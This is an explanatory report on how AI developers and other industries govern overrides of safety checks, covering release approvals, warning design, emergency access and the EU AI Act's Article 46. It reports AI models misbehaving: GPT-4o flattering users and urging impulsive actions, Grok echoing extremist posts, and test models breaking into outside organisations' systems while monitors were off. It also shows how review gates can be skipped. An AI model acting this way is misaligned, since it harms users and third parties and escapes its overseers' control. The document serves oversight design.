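On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company acknowledged that this person had circumvented its code review process for such changes. In the statement, xAI did not name the person or explain how they had bypassed the review.

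A similar incident had occurred in February, when users noticed that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and xAI reversed it. So the company had known for three months that one person could change the instructions of a product used by millions.

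After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could check them, add measures to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The evidence on whether the remedies worked is mixed. xAI published the instructions, but in July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised, so the episode doesn't show that anyone bypassed the review again. Either a reviewer approved the update or it took a route that the review didn't cover. The monitoring team, if it was working by then, did not stop the update from running for 16 hours. Publishing the instructions helped outsiders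 less than it might have, because they could read the prompt but not the surrounding code.

Before May, xAI apparently had a rule that required review, but its systems let a change go live without it. Such a rule only stops people who follow it, so the developer also has to remove people's ability to publish directly. Only the release system should hold the credentials for changing the live product, and it should reject any change unless a second person has approved that exact version. Any later edit should require new approval.

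On GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, a project can require a second person to approve a change before it joins the protected version. Under the standard branch protection rules, this requirement doesn't apply to administrators unless somebody turns on another setting, so a company could truthfully describe its review as mandatory while a dozen senior engineers with administrator rights could still skip it.

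Even a strict system has administrators who could weaken it, so two people should have to approve changes to the release system itself. This fits OpenAI's stated principle of limiting access in line with separation of duties. The developer should build its emergency route into the same system, so that an on-call colleague can approve an urgent change in minutes. Two people could still collude to bypass the checks, but one person acting alone could not. An assessor can test the system by asking an engineer to try to release a harmless, unreviewed change to see whether the system blocks it.

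### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the final say on a release to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and decides after a year whether to reappoint them. Leadership can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

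The advisory group does have some authority of its own. It can ask for deeper tests, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore can't easily hide this from staff. The public knows less about the group. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, points out that the framework does not identify the group's members.

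At OpenAI, only the board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. The company adopted the committee's recommendations, including independent governance for safety, in its *Update on safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left it. In October 2025, as a condition of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that the committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

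The board's power to reverse a decision is a strong check only if the board knows there is a decision to reverse. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require leadership to tell the committee before releasing a model against the advisory group's recommendation. Adding that requirement would burden OpenAI very little, because the board would only have to be told in time to object, not approve the release.

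This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, still refers readers to Appendix B for deployment governance. It also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for the purposes of EU rules. In August, OpenAI announced that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. No new version appears to be public yet.

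The breach in that title shows that deciding which work a check covers can matter as much as deciding who may override it. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model, because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. At the time OpenAI did not apply the monitoring to every run in which a model used tools, so nobody needed permission to go without it. Leaving a powerful model outside a check should therefore need the same approval as overriding the check.

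Outsiders also can't easily tell who uses the authority that the framework grants. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relays a Financial Times report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company broke up its preparedness team in July 2026 and gave biological and cyber risk separate owners. In August, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of its hacking abilities, but it has not said who made that decision. Splitting the work may have put it closer to the experts, but it may also have left nobody with the view of all the risks that an approver needs.

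The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, calls the framework's requirement circular, because OpenAI had not published the standard and was certifying its own compliance. The post accepts that the board committee's review has some value. But an approver who can also write the standard has more power than Appendix B alone suggests.

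Anthropic has given its safety officer a larger role. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. OpenAI's text does not require such notice, but both of Anthropic's decision-makers were company executives. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a danger threshold only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate, and it named several internal councils that might fill this role. Both companies have since revised these documents.

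Other developers are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed published documents, and a company may have better arrangements than it publishes. But outsiders cannot rely on unpublished arrangements, and neither can an employee who needs to know in an emergency whose approval counts.

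### Releases and tests without the joint safety board's approval

OpenAI and Microsoft once jointly ran a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before either company released them. Accounts of what happened in 2022 and 2023 come mainly from former insiders and journalists.

In June 2024 the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 for a small number of users without the board's prior review. OpenAI said it was proud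 of its safety record.

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in March 2025, taken from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to this account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the evidence and found approval for only one of them. The independent directors learned of the Indian test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

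In the 2023 episode, by the same account, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the joint board's review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. This does not prove that OpenAI released the model without review. After the directors dismissed Altman and he returned, OpenAI commissioned a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that his dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety. That finding concerns the directors' motives and does not resolve the question of the missing approvals.

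The Indian test is the best established of these events because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. It resembles the xAI case, except that it involved a large company's product staff rather than one employee. The joint board had a right to approve, but Microsoft could run the model on its own systems without the board's consent. A key that the board could withhold would have been more useful to it than a written right. The disputed claim about GPT-4 Turbo, if true, is an example of what the third audit test is meant to detect, a release that someone has described in a way that puts it outside the review.

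By October 2023, OpenAI was describing the joint board alongside its new Preparedness Framework and warning that their roles "may evolve over time". Appendix B of the framework's 2025 version does not mention the joint board.

### Whether safety staff should have a veto

One response to this history is to let the head of safety block a release. The main objection is that a veto blurs accountability. Today, if a chief executive releases a dangerous model, everyone knows who made the decision. If the head of safety must also agree, the chief executive can say that safety approved it, and the head of safety can say that they were only checking for particular dangers. Executives may also think less carefully about risk once somebody else has the job of stopping them. And safety staff get the blame for a disaster but little credit for a useful product, which gives them a reason to refuse too often.

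These are real problems, but careful drafting can mostly solve the first. A hospital pharmacist can refuse to dispense a prescription while the doctor remains responsible for the treatment. Similarly, the chief executive can answer for every release and the head of safety for every consent or refusal, each with written reasons. Advice without a veto also blurs responsibility, since a leader can describe almost any decision as "informed by" the advisers.

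Excessive refusals need a different remedy. The head of safety should have to answer within a fixed time, and the chief executive should be able to appeal a refusal to the board. The appeal keeps one official from blocking a product indefinitely and ensures the board hears about the disagreement before the release.

A veto is weak if the chief executive can dismiss the person who uses it. Banks have faced this problem with their chief risk officers. In 2015 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended that a bank remove its chief risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and that it generally disclose the removal publicly. An AI developer could adopt the same rules for its head of safety. There is no good evidence yet on how often a head of safety at an AI developer would use a veto, or how often they would be right.

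The case for a veto is strongest where a fault could cause severe, irreversible harm, because a wrongful refusal would only cause a delay. For a reversible fix to a live product, approval from a second on-call engineer is enough, and involving the head of safety would mainly slow the fix by hours.

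## Designing the moment of override: warnings, reasons and hard blocks

Most overrides happen on a screen and take a few seconds. A warning appears, and the user either stops or clicks past it. Their choice depends partly on how many other warnings surround the important one, how much information it gives, and which button is easiest to press. A trade that went wrong at Citigroup in 2022 is an unusually clear example because two British regulators later published detailed accounts of it.

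### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main facts. On a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. A tool that traders could use to assemble such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for the order's value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

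The trader checked the total in a field that normally displayed the order's value. But the price feed for that field was down, and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could either override all the soft warnings together or cancel the whole order, and chose to override without scrolling down. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because price data was missing. A final confirmation box showed a value of about $196 billion for the orders that the hard blocks had not stopped, and the trader clicked OK.

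| What happened | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The order system sent on for trading | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| The firm actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trading system was selling in small slices over the day, which limited the damage, but an index of European shares still fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. The trader noticed a strange figure in a risk report at 9:07 and cancelled the rest of the sale at 9:10. Nobody else had raised the alarm. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders. A second monitoring team, whose software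 had filtered out most of the relevant alerts, sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The firm lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London got the same limit eleven days after the accident. Even a rough limit would have worked, since $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell and less than a hundredth of what the trader entered. At the time of the accident, London's hard block on value applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so most of them passed.

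A better warning, such as a single line at the top showing $444 billion, might have been enough. But the trader also clicked through a box that showed $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale. By then they had checked the order once and dismissed one window, and they may have stopped reading. A soft warning, even a clear one, therefore can't be the only protection against a mistake of this size.

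Citigroup had earlier signs that traders were clicking through these windows. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that managers were not monitoring whether overrides of soft warnings in this order system were appropriate, and that this could disrupt the market. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed a similar window whose warning was correct, which led to a small loss. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader explained that the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

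### How often doctors override drug warnings

Hospital prescribing software checks each prescription and warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that interact badly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

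Researchers usually judge whether an override was a mistake by asking pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's chart and compare the prescriber's reason with clinical guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of many kinds of drug warning. Across the studies, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For allergy warnings, reviewers approved of at least 63% of overrides in every study that reported a figure. For drug interaction warnings, they approved of between 0% and 95%.

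Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so most of that spread probably comes from differences in the warnings and in the criteria for a good override. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found a wide range for inappropriate overrides, from 3.2% to over 90%, so any single figure for how often doctors are wrong to override would be misleading.

When people override a warning, the warning is often at fault. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 20 warnings that doctors frequently overrode. Reviewers read the records for 382 cases and found that the warning was clinically relevant in 28 (7.3%). The researchers chose these warnings because they suspected they were poor, so the figure doesn't apply to drug warnings in general.

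An override rate alone is hard to interpret. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 warnings, 73 of them relevant. One overrides the 927 irrelevant warnings and acts on the rest, while the other overrides 927 at random, including about 68 of the relevant ones. Both have an override rate of 92.7%. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know how many warnings were relevant and how many of those each doctor overrode.

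Some warnings appear only because of a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a warning meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when outpatient staff opened the record. Others appear too often. At the two hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and clinicians overrode 95% of all warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alarms make overriding a habit, so clinicians also miss warnings that could prevent harm.

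Override rates aren't always high. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors using one Saudi system overrode only 22% to 29% of warnings, depending on the type of visit. Tailoring warnings to the patient may also help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings shown when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, but only about 4% when the patient had not. This difference looks more like judgement than automatic dismissal, although some of the overrides may have been routine renewals of old prescriptions.

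Few researchers have checked what happened to the patients, and only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. In the earlier review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that assessed harm found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

### Reasons, delays, calls and blocks

The simplest way to make people think before overriding is to ask them why, and most hospital software does this with a menu. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 6,551 overrides at a hospital in Medina. The most common reason, at 33%, was "Will Monitor as Recommended", which a doctor can pick without having read the recommendation. In the study of two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of cases had no recorded reason. Menu answers are quick to give and easy to count, but a reviewer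 can't learn much from these.

A typed reason takes more effort than a menu choice and can be more specific, but a user in a hurry can type "urgent" every time. None of these studies compared the two. Asking for information that the software can check is more promising. If the order system had asked the Citigroup trader to type the intended value of the sale, it could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and stopped the order. An AI developer's release software could similarly ask for the name and score of the failed evaluation before it accepts an override.

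There is no direct evidence here for a forced delay, such as a button that stays inactive for 30 seconds. The FCA believes that well-designed windows help traders to pause and reflect, but it didn't test any. Keeping a warning on screen doesn't guarantee action, either. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tracked warnings sent to doctors' electronic inboxes after older patients left hospital. When doctors did not go on to open the patient's record, they had typically kept the warning on screen for 15 seconds. A short delay is almost no burden in a rare emergency, but if the screen appears 50 times a day, people will resent the delay and look at something else.

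The same study offers some support for warnings that tell users what to do. Doctors immediately opened the patient's record after 28% of warnings that only gave information, 47% of those that recommended a test and 55% of those that recommended a change of medication. The last figure is rough because it is based on only 31 warnings. The warnings also failed at their main purpose, since in the original randomised trial they neither increased follow-up visits nor reduced hospital readmissions.

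These warnings went to an inbox, whereas a pop-up interrupts the user. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, randomised trials support only alerts that interrupt. Even when software shows doctors an alert, the effect is unreliable. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies that used alerts to discourage unhelpful tests and treatments.

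Requiring a call to a colleague is more demanding. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes blocks that a doctor can pass only after consulting an expert, such as a pharmacist. No study here measures how many errors this catches, but unlike another click, it makes the requester describe the action aloud. Someone who has to tell a colleague that they are about to sell $196 billion of shares is likely to notice the number. In the smaller Citigroup incident of 2020, the trader worked out what had gone wrong after going through it with a colleague.

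The screen can also show a notice that somebody will review the override. The nearest evidence is a trial in which e-mail warnings greatly reduced repeat offences among hospital staff who had opened records without permission, but those warnings came after the misuse. A notice might deter someone who knows they have no good reason to override, but it would have done little to stop the Citigroup trader, who thought the order was correct. The notice also has to be true, because staff will soon learn if nobody reads the log.

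Hard blocks have the clearest effect and the clearest drawback. At Citigroup they stopped $248 billion of orders, while the soft warnings stopped none. But *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a hospital warning that was close to a hard block and led to clinically important delays in treatment. The best arrangement is probably a few soft warnings below a high threshold and, above it, a hard block that only a second person can lift. The few checks that should never be overridden need a block that nobody can lift. No trial has tested this combination at an AI developer.

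### Warnings and approvals in a release pipeline

Release software can easily bury a serious warning among minor ones. Suppose an engineer is about to release a new version of a model, and the software lists 40 warnings. Thirty-nine concern slow tests, missing labels and small style changes. The other is a failed evaluation of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. All 40 have the same amber icon, and one button dismisses them all. An engineer who has pressed that button at every release for a year will probably press it again.

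The developer should first delete warnings that nobody needs to act on. It can find these by checking which warnings people nearly always override and having an expert judge whether the overrides were justified. A failed safety evaluation should appear on its own, with the score, the threshold and the name of the person who can help. Each failure should require a separate decision, so that nobody can override a serious one while dismissing a trivial one.

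The developer also needs a check on the release as a whole. Citigroup's London desk lacked a similar check, a limit on the total order. A new version might score slightly worse than the previous one on twelve evaluations, with no single result bad enough for a hard block. Together, the lower scores could mean that something has gone wrong in training. A simple rule would block the release if more than a set number of safety scores had fallen.

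Skip options need particular care because they can make a missing test look like a pass. GitHub marks a job as "success" if a condition in the job's settings caused it to be skipped, even if the project requires that job. An engineer could therefore write a condition that skips a slow evaluation for "minor" versions, and everyone would then see a green tick. Release software should give "not run" its own status and treat it as a failure until somebody authorises an override.

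Approvals fail in a similar way when there are too many. In the study by Amroze and colleagues, about half the warnings went to doctors who had received more than 450 other notifications in the previous week. Software reviewers are under growing pressure too. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large organisations were already short of review capacity before AI agents began proposing changes.

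An approver who has two hours a day for requests that each take ten minutes to read properly can handle 12. If 60 arrive, the approver has two minutes for each and will be signing without forming an independent opinion. The developer can then add approvers, automate the harmless cases or reduce the number of requests. It should also record how long approvers spend on each request. A median of 20 seconds for changes that take ten minutes to read would mean that the approval was only a soft warning in practice.

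Jarmak also distinguishes an advisory review from an effective gate. Work can still go ahead after an advisory review records a rejection. An effective gate connects the decision to the software that carries it out, so a rejection stops the work. Developers sometimes need nonbinding advice, but they should know which of their checks are only advisory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update after some of its testers had noticed something was wrong.

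### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

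Before the launch, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

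OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

No check had failed, so this launch was not an override in the strict sense, and even a complete log of overrides would not have included it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also had tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

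The user trial was also poorly suited to finding the fault. It measured whether people liked the answers, and a model that flatters people may well score higher. OpenAI had added a similar signal to the training, rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. Testing each change separately could miss that, much as Citigroup's limits on single stocks missed the size of the whole order.

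OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that test results about behaviour can now stop a release. It is less clear whether a vague doubt like the one in 2025 could, because the 2025 post does not explain who decides whether a doubt is serious enough or how many testers must share it.

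One way to give such doubts weight would be a fixed hold, in which any expert tester could delay a release by, say, three days while colleagues tried to turn the impression into a test. After that, the person responsible for the release could go ahead only by overriding the objection in writing. For an update to a chatbot's personality, three more days with the old version would have inconvenienced users very little. The effect of such holds over a year is harder to estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

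## Limiting what an override permits and how long it lasts

Permission to skip a check can easily cover more work than the emergency requires or last long after the emergency ends. Six limits help prevent this: a narrow scope, an expiry time, a named user, compensating controls, a tested way to undo the change, and automatic restoration of the normal check. The earlier example shows how they work. Criminals are breaking into two accounts an hour, and engineers want to release a fix without waiting for a 48-hour test.

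### The six limits

The override should cover one check on one exact version of the fix. If the approver waives "safeguards tests for the account fix" without specifying the version, an engineer could add an unrelated improvement and release it under the same permission.

Overrides should expire because small risks add up. Suppose 3% of versions contain a serious fault that the test would catch. Skipping the test once carries a 3% risk, which the engineers can justify if they can withdraw the fix quickly. If nobody ends the override and the team skips the test for 20 versions in a row, the chance of releasing at least one serious fault is about 46%. A sensible time limit is the length of the skipped test plus some slack, or about three days here.

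Emergency access to an account can end when the time runs out, but a release is harder to undo because the new version is already running. The approver should therefore decide beforehand what will happen if the new version hasn't passed the test by the deadline. Restoring the old version would let the criminals back in, so it might be better to switch off the feature they are exploiting. Engineers should test the fallback before the release, since an untested one may fail. For instance, the old software may be unable to read data that the new version has saved. An expiry date cannot limit an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

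One named person should hold the permission. If the whole on-call team holds it, a dozen people can use it, and each may assume that someone else is watching the deadline.

A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that applies during the bypass. It has to protect against the same harm as the skipped check, and it has to be new, because monitoring that was already running doesn't replace the check. Here, an engineer who watches for exposed accounts all weekend and can withdraw the fix within minutes would be more useful than releasing the fix to 5% of accounts first, as many software teams would. A partial release would limit the damage from a faulty fix, but it would also leave 95% of accounts open to the criminals and lose nearly all the benefit of hurrying.

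When an override expires, the release system should automatically require the skipped test again. Renewing the override should need new approval, preferably from someone who didn't approve the original. After two renewals, the developer should stop treating the case as an emergency and ask a committee whether to grant a standing exemption.

### Firefighter accounts at banks and listed companies

Large companies have built several of these limits into their accounting software. Staff normally can't change live financial records directly, but if a payroll run crashes at night, somebody has to repair it. Companies that use SAP software often keep a "firefighter" account for such repairs, a separate administrator account with wide powers that a user has to check out before using.

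According to SAP Audits, a consultancy's website, a session starts when the requester records the business reason and the system involved, and an approver releases the account. Typically the user also picks a reason code from a list, and the right to use the account has an end date. The software logs what the user runs during the session. By default, it then sends the log to a reviewer, called a controller, according to a guide on SAP Community, SAP's user forum. A good controller is someone responsible for the affected part of the business, such as the head of payroll, not the administrator who made the repair.

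American listed companies have a particular reason to restrict these accounts. The law requires them to assess their controls over financial reporting, and one person with unlimited access can bypass most of those controls.

EU rules on computer systems at banks and other financial firms, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, make many of the limits compulsory. Firms must grant emergency access only as the need arises, withdraw it "without undue delay" when it is no longer necessary, and be able to identify who did what at all times. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. Firms must also have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that fails. After an emergency change, they must document it, reassess it and approve it, even if it was only a temporary workaround. They must protect their logs against tampering and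 detect logging failures.

These rules set no maximum length for emergency access. Firms must update access rights on their most important systems at least every six months, so a right that somebody forgot to withdraw could last about that long. An AI developer can use a timer to end emergency access much sooner.

Many of the reported problems with firefighter accounts concern the review of their logs. SAP's support note *Firefighter logs are not processed when no controller is maintained* covers logs that go unprocessed because nobody has assigned a reviewer. It also mentions a setting that allows firefighters with no controller, so a company can apparently use emergency access without a working review. SAP's *GRC Firefighter log not showing the reason code details for reviewer* concerns reviewers who can't see a description of the user's reason. SAP's *Firefighter Log Summary Report too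 much technical for FF Controllers* covers customers' complaints that the log is too technical for the people who review it.

Growing use of firefighter accounts has also left organisations with weeks or months of unreviewed logs, according to SAPinsider's *Putting Out Fires*. By default, controllers receive logs even of sessions in which the user did nothing, and the SAP Community guide warns that comments on an empty log make auditors suspicious. *Leveraging Analytics to Uncover and Correct Firefighter Issues* (Gordy and Thomasetti, 2024) lists the difficulty of finding owners who know enough to review the logs effectively. SAP Audits adds that companies without a proper firefighter process accumulate support staff who still hold permanent access from past emergencies. These sources show which failures occur but not how common they are, and consultants have an interest in describing problems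 they can fix.

Government auditors provide firmer evidence, though about public bodies rather than banks. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Internal controls and governance 2024* (2024) examined 26 of the Australian state's largest agencies and found that nine did not effectively restrict or monitor access to privileged accounts, which have unusual powers. iTnews' *NSW agencies found wanting in privileged access review* reports that one agency created three undocumented privileged accounts for two IT projects, and that at another, repeated login attempts locked privileged accounts and nobody investigated.

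An internal audit by the Government of Canada found that managers properly reviewed every year who held sensitive access rights, but nobody monitored what those people did with them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by keeping an accurate list of who may skip a test but never checking what those people release. An auditor for the City of College Station, in Texas, suggested creating temporary roles for emergencies, which would at least shorten the list.

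### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also contains a temporary exception. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls, must normally put them through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the law's requirements. Under *Article 46*, a national authority can allow a specific system into use before the assessment is complete.

The authority can grant permission only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. Commercial urgency is not one of these reasons. The permission applies in one country for a limited period while the assessment continues.

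Police and civil protection authorities can act even faster. Suppose a flood overwhelms a region's emergency lines, and the civil protection service wants to rank the calls with a system that nobody has assessed. If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, the service can start using the system immediately and request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If its request is refused, the service must stop using the system at once and discard all the results.

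An AI developer could easily adopt a rule that if a reviewer later rejects an override, the developer must withdraw the version and delete anything it made with that version, such as training data for another model. Having to discard the results makes it less tempting to act first and ask later. The rule can't undo everything, though. If dispatchers have already sent an ambulance to the wrong street because of a ranking, deleting the ranking won't reverse the delay.

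Article 46 waives the formal proof that a system meets the requirements, but not the requirements themselves. The authority can give permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. It must decide this before the assessment is complete, so it may have to rely on thin evidence. The condition is still useful, because an approver who considers only urgency can forget to ask whether the system is good enough. An AI developer could require its approvers to state in writing why they expect the version to pass the skipped test.

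The national authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of each authorisation, though it may withhold sensitive operational data about law enforcement. If none of them objects within 15 days, the authorisation counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission consults those involved and decides whether it is justified, and if it is not, the authority must withdraw it. The article does not suspend the authorisation in the meantime, so in a short emergency the objection may arrive after the system has finished its task.

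Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, more than a year before most of the rules it provides an exception to will apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) postponed the classification of high-risk systems and the main requirements for them. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those in certain regulated products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 46 is in the fifth, as Prighter's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure* shows. Article 46 also concerns particular high-risk uses, not the release of general-purpose models, so developers such as OpenAI can copy its design but will seldom be able to rely on it.

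### Tests run without the usual safeguards

Standing exemptions often have none of these limits. In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability, which both companies had deliberately run without their usual safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reported its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

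An auditor would ask four questions about such an exemption. The companies' announcements answer only two of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved switching the safeguards off? | Not stated | Not stated |
| For how long? | No end date given | No end date given |
| What replaced them? | An isolated test environment | A partner's test environment, which both companies believed was isolated |
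| Who was watching? | The main monitors were not running | Mostly automated reviews of a sample of tests, afterwards |

Somebody at each company must have decided that these tests could run without safeguards, but neither company has named the person or committee in its announcements. OpenAI said that its board's safety committee was overseeing the investigation, but that doesn't mean the committee approved the test. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it assesses requests to lower safeguards in outside testers' evaluations, so it presumably had some process for such requests. OpenAI's governance framework covers models in internal use only "in some cases", so its normal risk assessment doesn't automatically extend to every internal test.

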